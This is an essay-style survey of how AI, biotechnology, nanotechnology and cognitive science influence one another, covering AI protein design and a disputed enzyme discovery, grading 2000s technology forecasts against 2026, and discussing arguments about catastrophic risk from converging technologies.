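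Neuroscience once helped AI much more than it does now. Artificial neural networks go back to a simplified mathematical model of a nerve cell that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943. Experiments on cats around 1960 showed that some cells in the visual system respond to edges in one small part of the scene, and computer scientists later built the same arrangement into image-recognition programs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of work on machine translation at Google in 2017 and draws little on brain research. A chapter in Bainbridge and Roco's 2006 collection described processors modelled on the connections between nerve cells in mammals. Most AI developers instead use chips that engineers first developed for computer graphics, which multiply large tables of numbers very quickly.

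### Protein structure and design

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and most proteins work only after the chain has folded into a particular shape. Finding a single shape in the laboratory could take months or years. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted many shapes from their amino acid sequences, with accuracy close to that of experiments. It had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over several decades. It also compared related proteins from different species, because two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for about 200 million proteins. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) describes a newer atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures, produced by the non-profit Biohub.

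Protein design reverses the problem, so the researcher starts with a job and looks for a sequence that will do it. The usual job is to bind, or attach tightly, to a target such as a molecule on the surface of a cancer cell. Many modern drugs work this way. Older methods of finding such proteins include immunising animals and screening huge collections of proteins to see which ones stick. *Latent-X* (2025) notes that these methods use a lot of resources and give researchers no control over where on the target the protein attaches.

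Biohub says that developing one binder ready for preclinical work usually takes three to four years, and that its ESMFold2 model can produce designs for testing in days. This comparison overstates the time saved, because a design may still fail one of the many tests that a finished candidate has already passed. However, ESMFold2 did produce binders for all five of the cancer and immune-system targets that Biohub's researchers chose, and laboratory tests confirmed that the binders worked.

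Until recently an expert still had to choose and run the software, which could take days or weeks. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether an AI agent could do this work. They put the working knowledge of a design project into one long prompt, without specifying which part of the target to aim for or what structure or sequence to start from. Claude ran specialised protein models that anyone can use. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), 354 of Claude's 1,320 designs bound to their targets, with at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* gives success rates of 22% to 35%, depending on the set-up, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic considers typical.

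Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins, so the results don't rest on Anthropic's own measurements. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports a 40% success rate on one target, compared with 3.7% for the people who had entered an earlier competition. This comparison is weaker evidence, because those people may have had older tools and a public competition attracts beginners as well as experts. Adaptyv Bio adds that the targets came from its own past competitions and benchmarks, so earlier attempts on many of them were already public. We can therefore infer less from success on these targets about proteins that nobody has managed to bind. Much of the credit also belongs to the specialised models, since Claude did the expert's part of the work.

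Other companies are trying to speed up the testing. BioSpace's *Manifold Bio Demonstrates Million-Scale Experimental Validation of AI-Driven Protein Binder Design* describes a single experiment in which Manifold Bio tested a million designs from an NVIDIA model and found binders for 68% of 127 targets. The targets were different, so this figure can't be compared directly with Claude's 14 out of 15. To deal with Weitzman's limit, Anthropic tried to choose better candidates, while Manifold Bio tried to test far more of them. Laboratory work still limits the speed of many projects. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, testing takes weeks even when the design is quick.

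### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had also found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Nobody had asked for this particular system, whereas designing a binder means solving a problem that someone has already set. The system contains a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, next to a long row of repeated DNA. The row resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

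The search began with one prompt asking Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases. The journalist 张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* that about 950 agents worked in parallel for 21 hours. They narrowed nearly 200,000 enzymes to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20. One agent noticed the evenly spaced repeats while reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme. The agent compared the repeats with known families, searched the literature and passed the case to people for review. Yoon and colleagues point out that ordinary software sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it misses anything odd that no one thought to specify.

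People did all the laboratory work and directed the later analysis. They showed that the repeats produce large amounts of RNA, in separate units, when the virus infects a bacterium. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, and they don't know what the system does for the virus. The system may have no practical use. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) notes that CRISPR also began as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA, but 25 years passed between the first report of those repeats in 1987 and their use as an editing tool.

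Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that the discovery was new. He says that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. They called the enzymes "jumbotrons", after the unusually large "jumbo" viruses that carry them. They had not published their results, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that they regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and gave it unpublished information in the process. Mestre fears that Anthropic used this information to train later models. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco who worked on neither project, said that many researchers knew about such systems.

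Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports that Mestre's main question is whether Claude reached the result by its own reasoning or drew partly on his team's work.

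No public evidence settles whether the Copenhagen results reached the model, and outsiders can't inspect its training data. If they did, the agents may have recognised a pattern already described to the model, and the case would be poor evidence that AI can notice something new. If they didn't, two groups found the same thing independently, which often happens in science. Either way, the agents sorted through nearly 200,000 enzymes in 21 hours. Comparing that with Copenhagen's four years would be unfair, because the Copenhagen team spent that time studying the enzymes as well as looking for them.

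### How uneven the influences are

Bainbridge and Roco expected the four fields to help one another unequally. They called nanotechnology and information technology "enablers" that give other fields new powers, and valued biotechnology and cognitive science mainly for what they could do for the body and mind. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits this division, except that information technology now has a wider reach than nanotechnology.

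AI is also speeding up work outside protein design. In a trial that eWeek describes, Claude interpreted raw data from two standard methods of chemical analysis in about 20 minutes each. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes a plan to have agents take over slow analysis and coordination in biology laboratories, which would leave people more time for discovery. In materials research, according to Nesta, machine learning has helped identify corrosion-resistant metals and better membranes for fuel cells. Most such reports come from companies that sell AI or from their partners, and they measure single tasks rather than how much faster a whole field is moving.

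Biology has probably gained most from AI because biologists had spent decades putting sequences and structures into public databases. AlphaFold could not have learned to predict protein shapes without those databases. Experts supply knowledge as well as data. According to Anthropic, when a team adapted Claude to diagnose rare diseases, Claude's usual approach differed so much from a doctor's that the team had to interview a specialist and write down each step. Such data and knowledge make AI better at biology or medicine but do little for AI in general, and a discovery such as a new protein binder doesn't make the next language model cheaper to train.

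Chips are the major exception, because no AI system can run without them. Biologists managed without AI for most of their history, so AI depends on chip fabrication more heavily than biology depends on AI. If chipmaking stopped improving, AI developers could still buy more of today's chips and write better programs, but they would lose one of their main sources of cheaper computing. By contrast, AI research would continue almost unchanged if biotechnology or cognitive science stopped improving. Customers in those fields do help pay for AI, as Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's account would suggest, but money from banks or advertisers can fund it just as well.

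## What the early forecasts predicted and what happened

Some contributors to Bainbridge and Roco's reports later predicted when the benefits they expected from convergence would arrive, and enough time has passed to check some of those dates. The forecasts put machines equal to the human brain last, which shows how little the early supporters of convergence expected from AI.

### The twenty benefits of 2002

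The 2002 report listed twenty benefits that convergence could bring within 10 to 20 years, or between 2012 and 2022. Three years later, Bainbridge asked 26 contributors to the convergence reports when each benefit would be substantially achieved. *Survey of NBIC Applications* gives the median answer for each benefit because a few people answered "never", which would have made an average impossible to calculate.

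| Median year | Benefits on the 2002 list |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Instant access to information suited to the person; better management through fast communication; wearable sensors that track health and surroundings |
| 2020 | Faster learning for everyone; cooperation across languages, cultures and professions; stronger national security; more creative engineers and artists; better public understanding of the forces that shape people's lives; factories that combine mass production with custom design; higher farm yields through cheap sensors; sciences transformed by one another's methods |
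| 2025 | Robots and software agents that fit human goals; a healthier and more durable body; treatments that make up for many disabilities and end some |
| 2030 | Broadband links between brain and machine; materials with exactly the desired properties; control of the genetics of people, animals and crops; safe, cheap and fast transport; a unified school curriculum, from the nanoscale to the cosmos |
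| 2050 | Profitable use of the Moon, Mars or asteroids |

Nine of the twenty medians fall after 2022, so the contributors were already less optimistic than the report many of them had helped write.

Bainbridge also asked about fifty narrower applications and six very broad ones, for a total of 76. The contributors scored the benefit of each from 0 to 10. The highest average was 9.2, for the technical means to guarantee enough food, clean air and clean water (forecast for 2030). The lowest was 4.5, for soldiers who control weapons by thought (forecast for 2045). Bainbridge treated the dates as a rough measure of how far each goal was from being reached and did not expect them to be accurate.

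Of the 76 forecasts, 41 were due to come true by the end of 2025. Many are too vague to grade, such as the forecast that convergence would "greatly reshape business and organizations" by 2025. Others are specific enough to compare with the state of technology in 2026.

### Brain implants

The 2002 report predicted that fast links between brains and machines would transform factory work, control cars, ensure military superiority and make new sports and art forms possible. Brain implants have improved greatly since then, but doctors use them for a much narrower purpose.

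On 13 March 2026 China became the first country to approve a brain-computer interface for sale. The device, called NEO, is about the size of a coin and sits in the skull, with its electrodes on the membrane that surrounds the brain (Isaacs-Thomas, 2026, *ICYMI*). A computer decodes the signals the electrodes pick up and moves a robotic glove so the wearer can grasp things. NEO is for people aged 18 to 60 who are partly paralysed by a neck injury and can still move their upper arms a little. One test patient used it at home for nine months to eat, drink and move objects.

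Speech implants have made similar progress. Casey Harrell has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that Harrell produced two million words over two years with no researchers present, and that he works full time. That is about 2,700 words a day, or 49 minutes of talking at his speed of 56 words a minute. The 99% figure comes from controlled tests, so his accuracy in daily use may be lower. His speed is also far below "broadband". As plain text, 56 words a minute is about 45 bits a second, while a dial-up modem of the late 1990s could carry up to 56,000 bits a second.

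Bainbridge's contributors also expected devices connected to the nervous system to "significantly enhance" human performance by 2030. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has worked with more than 30 participants. In November 2026 it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the kind a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the agency has not approved the implant itself. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists active trials on controlling a computer or robotic arm and on decoding speech, and a future trial on restoring vision. All three are for people with severe disabilities, and none tests whether the implant enhances performance in healthy people.

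Evidence on the safety of brain implants is limited even for patients. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, notes that studies are small, some include the same participants, and long-term follow-up is incomplete. If an implant stops working, people may also lose abilities they have come to depend on. A paralysed person may reasonably accept these risks, but it would be hard to justify the same operation for a healthy factory worker. The forecast for 2030 will therefore probably fail, although the forecast that technology would make up for many disabilities by 2025 has partly come true.

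### Genomes and brain maps

The contributors expected that sequencing each person's genome would become technically and economically possible by 2035, and it did so long before then. UMGC, the University of Minnesota's genomics centre, has a machine that reads a human genome with $60 of chemicals, covering each position about thirty times on average to catch errors. The full price is higher because it includes the machine, staff and analysis. The machine spreads the DNA over a spinning silicon wafer of the kind chipmakers use, so part of the saving comes from another of the four fields.

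The same forecast also predicted that "we will fully understand genetic variations in human performance", which has not happened. Height is one of the easiest traits to study. In 2022 Loïc Yengo and colleagues compared the DNA of 5.4 million people and found about 12,000 variants linked to height, which together accounted for around 40% of the differences in height among people of European ancestry and less in other groups. Performance in sport or at work is much harder to measure than height. The contributors may have been too pessimistic about reading genomes because they were asked to give a single date for both reading and understanding them.

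The median forecast for a complete map of the connections in the human brain was 2050. The maps of a fly's brain and of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain show that the method works, and in 2024 Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a similar map of a cubic millimetre of human brain. It contains about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections, and the images take up 1,400 terabytes. A whole brain is more than a million times larger, so images at the same level of detail would fill well over a billion terabytes, and people would still have to check the software's output for mistakes. Finishing by 2050 is conceivable, but it would require enormous gains in imaging speed and computing.

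### Information, advisers and molecular motors

The forecast of instant information "anywhere in the world" by 2015 has come true for most people, though later than expected. The International Telecommunication Union estimated in 2025 that 6 billion people were online and 2.2 billion were not.

The median forecast was that by 2025 many people would carry a personalised system that understood their emotions and acted as "an artificial intelligence advisor". In October 2025 OpenAI reported that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Many of them carry it on their phones, ask it about their feelings and decisions, and let it save facts about them. Whether it "understands" emotions is debatable, but the forecast was made twenty years ahead and was almost exactly right about when this new kind of product would arrive.

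The forecast for molecular motors is harder to grade. The contributors expected them to be mass-produced by 2040 for uses such as making materials and treating disease. Three chemists shared the 2016 Nobel Prize for synthetic molecular machines, but these remain laboratory devices. Living cells make natural motors, however, and Oxford Nanopore sells DNA sequencers that use a motor protein to feed DNA through a tiny pore. On a generous reading, that protein is already a mass-produced molecular motor. The contributors probably meant something more ambitious, closer to Drexler's assemblers, which many chemists think are unworkable.

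### Nine forecasts compared with 2026

| Application | Median year | Benefit (0–10) | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant, tailored information anywhere | 2015 | 8.3 | International Telecommunication Union: 6 billion people online in 2025 | Mostly right, but late |
| Personal AI adviser | 2025 | 7.0 | OpenAI: 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in 2025 | Right, if "understands" is read loosely |
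| Treatments for many disabilities, with some ended | 2025 | 8.6 | Isaacs-Thomas: first brain-computer interface on sale | Partly right |
| Broadband links between brain and machine | 2030 | 6.4 | Silverman: Neuralink's device still experimental | Unlikely by the date |
| Nervous-system devices that enhance performance | 2030 | 6.8 | Neuralink: trials only for severe disabilities | Unlikely by the date |
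| Sequencing of each person's genome | 2035 | 6.6 | UMGC: $60 of chemicals per genome | Sequencing early, full understanding far off |
| Mass-produced molecular motors | 2040 | 7.5 | Oxford Nanopore: natural motor proteins in sequencers | Not yet, except on a generous reading |
| Complete map of the brain's connections | 2050 | 7.8 | Shapson-Coe and colleagues: one cubic millimetre | Not yet |
| Machines functionally equal to the human brain | 2085 | 5.6 | AGI Society: research-level mathematics, but no agreed test of AGI | Disputed, and far ahead of the date |

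These nine forecasts are not a random sample of the 76, so their grades don't give an overall success rate. The last row has the largest error, since people already disagree about whether AI has reached human level, almost sixty years before the median forecast date.

### Why human-level AI came last

The contributors' median forecast for machines equal to the brain was 2085. They expected mass-produced molecular motors by 2040, and by 2050 they expected nanorobots to perform surgery and molecular machines to solve problems "on a global scale". Only two other applications had median forecasts later than 2050, both in 2070: a society that lets people decide for themselves what abilities they want, and a science that could describe human beliefs, desires and intentions as computational processes.

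The error may have come from assuming that engineers had to map the brain and explain how it works before they could build its equal. The dates fit that order, with a complete brain map due in 2050, a computational account of the mind in 2070, and the machine in 2085. Bainbridge printed no reasons, so this is a guess, but the assumption was common at the time. AI developers instead trained large networks on text and other data, which produced systems that can write software and prove theorems. They did this without a map of the brain or an accepted theory of how it thinks.

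The contributors also expected less from brain-like machines than people who put AGI first do today. They gave the machines a mean benefit score of 5.6, and only six of the 76 applications scored lower, four of them military. Some contributors may have thought the machines would change little, while others may have thought they would change a great deal for the worse. The mean could even result from a split between people who answered 10 and people who answered 1. The survey is therefore weak evidence of whether its participants would have accepted the effect claim, that AGI will change the world more than any other technology.

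### How much weight the survey can bear

With 26 answers, the median is halfway between the thirteenth and fourteenth. The median of 2085 could be the midpoint between answers of 2070 and 2100, and if so, changing a single answer could have moved it by 15 years. If the 26 had been a random sample of experts, the median for all experts would very probably lie between the eighth-earliest answer and the eighth-latest. Bainbridge did not print the individual answers, so the width of that range is unknown. The contributors were also not a random sample, because they had all written or spoken for a programme that promoted convergence.

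Few of the forecasters seem to have worked on AI. AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* infers this from the contributors to what appears to be one of the reports, who included the head of a behavioural science division at the National Science Foundation and someone from a defence agency. AI specialists might have given earlier dates. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups in 2012 and 2013, most of them AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2040. The comparison is imperfect because Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human jobs, and AI had advanced since the earlier forecasts.

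The wording is a bigger problem than the sample size. Contributors estimated when "the computing power and scientific knowledge will exist to build" machines functionally equivalent to the brain, so strictly, a forecast could come true without anyone building such a machine. "Functionally equivalent" might mean doing the same intellectual work, or it might also include controlling a body, learning from a few examples and having feelings. Someone who meant the second could still defend a date of 2085.

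Some of the medians are also hard to reconcile. The contributors expected control over human genetics in 2030, five years before affordable sequencing of each person's genome. They expected an adviser that understands its owner's emotions in 2025, but "humane machines" that adapt to each person's needs and way of communicating only in 2040. They apparently judged each item by how ambitious it sounded, without checking it against the others.

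Even so, the gap between the dates forecast for molecular machines and human-level AI is too wide to be explained by rounding or one unusual answer. It is good evidence that this group expected AI to mature late, and that their case for putting nanotechnology at the centre did not allow for AI arriving first. It is much weaker evidence that AGI matters most, because a technology that arrives early can still have less effect than one that arrives late. Confident people failed to foresee the order of events, which is also a reason to doubt today's confident forecasts about what AGI will do.

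### RAND's forecasts for 2020

In *The Global Technology Revolution 2020* (2006), Silberglitt, Antón and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, assessed 56 possible applications of biotechnology, nanotechnology, materials and information technology for the National Intelligence Council. They rated how likely each application was to be ready for commercial use by 2020, from "highly feasible" to "highly unlikely", rather than asking for a date. They separately judged whether markets and public policy would favour it.

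RAND did better than Bainbridge's contributors on some points. Its researchers called genetic screening for disease highly feasible by 2020. They thought "super soldiers" with greatly enhanced strength, endurance or senses were unlikely by then, whereas Bainbridge's contributors expected altered biochemistry to improve soldiers' endurance and performance by 2015. RAND also considered it "highly unlikely" that complex devices made by molecular manufacturing would be on sale by 2020, and none were. This is consistent with the survey, which had put molecular motors twenty years later.

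The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies and too pessimistic about others. They expected blood substitutes to be widely used in emergency medicine by 2020 and discussed one called PolyHeme, which American regulators rejected in 2009. They rated hydrogen vehicles highly unlikely, but Toyota began selling one in 2014. They also rated print-on-demand books unlikely, although an appendix to the same study noted that publishers were already producing them.

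RAND shared the survey's low expectations for AI. It expected robots that looked and moved in very human ways by 2020 but slower progress in artificial intelligence, so it imagined a "proxy bot", a humanlike body that a person would control from a distance. So far the opposite has happened, and software can do much of an office worker's thinking while robots still struggle with housework. RAND also doubted that a "robotic scientist", able to design and run its own experiments, would be ready by 2020. The report's appendix on information technology said that nuances of language "will likely never be captured" by methods such as machine translation, and that computers would not analyse the implications of emails, but language models now do both.

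Most of RAND's caution about AI was reasonable for 2020, but it was wrong to say "never". That forecast and the 2085 date both rest on the idea that machines would master language and thought last. However, RAND did not assess human-level AI as an application, so we can't tell from its study whether its researchers would also have placed it after molecular machines. The two sets of forecasts are also not independent, because both came from American experts working for government bodies in 2004 and 2005, when the most visible AI products were search engines and spam filters.

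## How converging technologies could cause a catastrophe

Bainbridge's contributors and RAND's researchers mostly tried to predict when useful products would be ready, while others who expected many of the same technologies worried about who would be able to use them. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) pointed out that the worst weapons of the twentieth century had been hard to make. A nuclear bomb needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes usually needed large facilities. He feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require only knowledge, so a few people could cause destruction on a scale that had once taken a government.

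Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, and Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, later made similar arguments. Together, the three essays give an argument with four premises:

1. Some products of these fields could copy themselves or kill on a vast scale.
2. As the fields converge, making such products takes less skill and money.
3. Defences lag behind the attacks they are meant to stop.
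4. Once many people can make such products, someone will use them or cause a disaster by accident.

If all four are true, a catastrophe becomes likely unless governments find some way to prevent it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball.

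Bostrom's main example, "easy nukes", changes one fact about physics. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without explaining why, and each person he told might have told others. If the government had closed every physics department, students would have guessed at the reason, and nobody could have collected all the world's glass and metal to keep people from building bombs.

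The example shows that people are safe from home-made nuclear bombs only because of a physical fact that nobody chose, but it doesn't show that an equally easy method of mass destruction exists. Bostrom calls that an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none exists.

He expects devastation only if technology keeps advancing while the world stays in his "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, about 1.2 billion today, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. Humanity could recover from either,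 so the hypothesis could be true even if none of these technologies carried an existential risk.

### Self-copying and mass killing

Smallpox, a microscopic virus that copies itself, killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, although a vaccine had existed since 1796. Joy feared self-replication most because a single replicating organism or machine, unlike a bomb, can become many.

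The evidence for machines is much weaker. No robot or nanoscale device can yet build a copy of itself from whatever it finds around it. Computer programs do copy themselves, but Joy, who worked on computer networks, accepted that the worst they did was disable a machine or a network. Nielsen replies that replicators have transformed the Earth at least twice, when life began and when microbes filled the air with oxygen. But the second change took many millions of years, so it is poor evidence that replicators could overwhelm the planet before anyone could respond.

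### Falling skill and cost

Nielsen uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow cheaply to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of such a recipe today, but he thinks researchers will probably discover one eventually. Convergence could make that discovery easier because each field can remove a different obstacle, as cheap sequencing and protein-design software already have in biology.

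The economist Robin Hanson writes in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, whether with guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked for but found no strong trend in the damage done by small groups. By one index of how deadly weapons are, Sandberg found that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equal per dollar.

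The history of Aum Shinrikyo also supports Hanson's view. This Japanese cult wanted to kill enormous numbers of people and had plenty of money and several trained scientists. Its biological attacks failed, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. Nielsen thinks developing such weapons is probably far easier today. AI systems may supply some of the skill the cult lacked, a possibility researchers have studied most closely in biology.

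A missing trend is weak evidence against a sudden discovery. A 1935 chart of explosive power would have given no hint of the atomic bomb. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, said the bomb would never go off. This argument is a fair reply to Hanson, but it makes the premise very hard to test. Nielsen admits that people's views often depend on their training, and that anyone who could describe a recipe for ruin in convincing detail would have good reason not to publish it. The evidence so far supports only the claim that some of the necessary steps have become cheaper.

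Nielsen would leave the problem to later generations if he did not expect superintelligence, which he thinks would greatly speed up the discovery of such recipes. He does not think perfectly obedient AI would solve this, since the person giving the orders might belong to a doomsday cult. He thinks the basic danger is the power AI gives to whoever directs it, and that AI with goals of its own is only one way for that power to do harm. If he is right, much of the risk from the other technologies is also a risk from AGI.

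### Defence and attack

Joy considered defensive shields against these technologies and rejected them. A missile shield that let through a few per cent of nuclear warheads would still leave cities destroyed. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological immune system to protect living things from dangerous replicators, but Joy feared that the system might itself attack living things. He concluded that shields would be at least as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop.

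That conclusion is too sweeping, since vaccination eradicated smallpox without creating anything comparably dangerous. There is better evidence that defences often arrive late. Testing took so long that mass vaccination against COVID-19 began only in December 2020, about eleven months after researchers designed the first mRNA vaccine. A more lethal virus could have killed a great many people in that time.

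Nielsen also gives evidence against his own fears. Over the past four centuries individuals have gained far more power, yet violence between people has declined and life has become safer. He thinks markets are good at making products safer when the harm to customers is visible. After early crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, other manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow or falls on everyone. Refrigerator makers replaced ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, with CFCs. These chemicals turned out to damage the ozone layer, and governments had to agree on a treaty to phase them out.

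In both cases people survived a failure and learned from it. A sufficiently deadly replicator might not allow a second attempt, so the long improvement in safety is less reassuring about replicators than about aircraft or refrigerators.

### One actor among many

The argument depends heavily on how many people could cause a catastrophe. Suppose each group with the ability has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one in any year, by malice or mistake. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade is then about 1% with ten groups and about 63% with 1,000. These numbers are invented, and they assume the groups act independently and governments learn nothing from near misses. But they show why wider access can matter even if almost everyone is responsible.

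Bostrom calls the people who would knowingly destroy civilisation the "apocalyptic residual", and finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from mass destruction. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how deadly a future weapon would be. One attacker might be able to kill anywhere from a million people to all eight billion, a range of about 13 doublings. If the weapon's power is equally likely to fall within each doubling, halving the number of attackers prevents devastation in one case out of 13, or about 8%.

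Very few people may have both the skill and the desire to cause a catastrophe. Someone who has spent ten years learning biology usually has a career and friends to lose, and most terrorists have goals that require survivors. But people can also do great harm by accident. Bostrom gives the example of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test. Scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons but got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

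In a reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid compared his essay with forecasts from the 1950s, when some people expected a nuclear power plant in every home and others expected a nuclear apocalypse. Neither happened, which is a good reason to distrust dramatic forecasts, but it doesn't show that the danger was small. The superpowers had about 70,000 warheads at their peak, and historians still disagree about how much luck it took to avoid a war.

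### The price of prevention

Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous research, and cited America's decision to abandon biological weapons and the international convention of 1972 that followed. The Soviet Union signed that convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Joy accepted that compliance would be difficult to check, and checking would be even harder for technologies that companies develop for ordinary customers.

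Bostrom thinks a complete halt to invention would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. He supports slowing particular technologies, but argues that only extremely effective policing could protect against easy mass destruction in general. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that software would monitor for suspicious activity. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output.

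Bostrom says he has left out most of the arguments against such a system. Hanson objects that anyone looking for new advantages of stronger government should look equally hard for new dangers. A government able to watch everyone could also make itself impossible to overthrow. The argument from vulnerability therefore gives a stronger reason to worry than to adopt any particular remedy.

### Drexler's assemblers and grey goo

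Molecular manufacturing is a difficult test of the argument because scientists disagree about whether it is possible. Chemists usually mix substances and let their molecules collide at random. Drexler's assemblers would instead press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot so that a bond forms only there. With this process, called mechanosynthesis, an assembler might build another assembler.

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a replicator that copied itself every 1,000 seconds. In ten hours, 36 doublings would turn one replicator into nearly 69 billion. Joy quotes Drexler's warning that tough artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Joy thought a simple laboratory accident could start this "grey goo" scenario.

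Doubling can continue only while there is enough energy and material. Some bacteria double almost as fast in ideal conditions, but they soon run out of food or get eaten. An artificial replicator might have no natural enemies, but it would still need to find the right elements and get rid of its waste heat.

Drexler himself came to think that talk of grey goo had drawn attention away from strategic competition between countries. *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) summarises a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix, which argued that machines that do not copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient for manufacturing. For example, a desktop factory could make the parts of a second factory but would be useless without the purified chemicals, power and instructions that people gave it. A free-living replicator would exist only if someone designed it on purpose.

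Gubrud already feared an arms race of this kind in 1997. It does not require cheap weapons or many skilled people. Bostrom describes it as a separate kind of vulnerability, in which powerful states gain so much by striking first that even two of them could devastate the world.

### Whether assemblers could work

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley thought that assemblers were impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters between Smalley and Drexler. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that the atoms in a molecule already hold together, so a machine only has to position the molecule, as enzymes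 do in living cells.

Smalley then pointed out that enzymes work in water and cannot make silicon, steel or most other materials of modern technology. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and that precise positioning would bring the right molecules together and keep the wrong ones apart. Smalley replied that pushing a boy and a girl together cannot make them fall in love. He thought the molecules would usually react in the wrong way, and that the ones that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

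Smalley's argument about fingers did not address what Drexler had proposed, and his claim that a liquid is essential was also wrong. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reproduces a 2004 letter in which Drexler wrote that no scientist had been willing to endorse that claim. Drexler co-founded the institute, but The New Atlantis (2004) also concluded that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him. However, a design that survives criticism can still fail when someone tries to build it. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, found no consensus on feasibility and little academic work directly on the question.

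### Building with atoms in 2025 and 2026

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has tested part of what is in dispute. According to *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post by one of its scientists, the company spent years filing patents before it released its first experimental paper in August 2025.

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally images single atoms by moving a sharp tip over a surface. The researchers use a modified version in which tall molecules, scattered over a silicon surface, each act as a tip and image a flat silicon chip held above them. Each molecule stands on three legs and carries two carbon atoms under an iodine cap. The researchers remove the cap, line up the molecule with a chosen spot on the chip, bring the two together and pull them apart. If the step works, the two carbon atoms stay on the chip.

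In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) report placing nine carbon pairs in an X shape. They also made four-atom chains by adding new pairs to ones already in place. They worked at about −269 °C, without water or enzymes. Success rates for the four steps in one sequence ranged from 84% to 97%, which gives about a 70% chance of completing all four. At 93% per step, a sequence of 100 steps would succeed less than once in a thousand attempts unless the researchers could correct mistakes.

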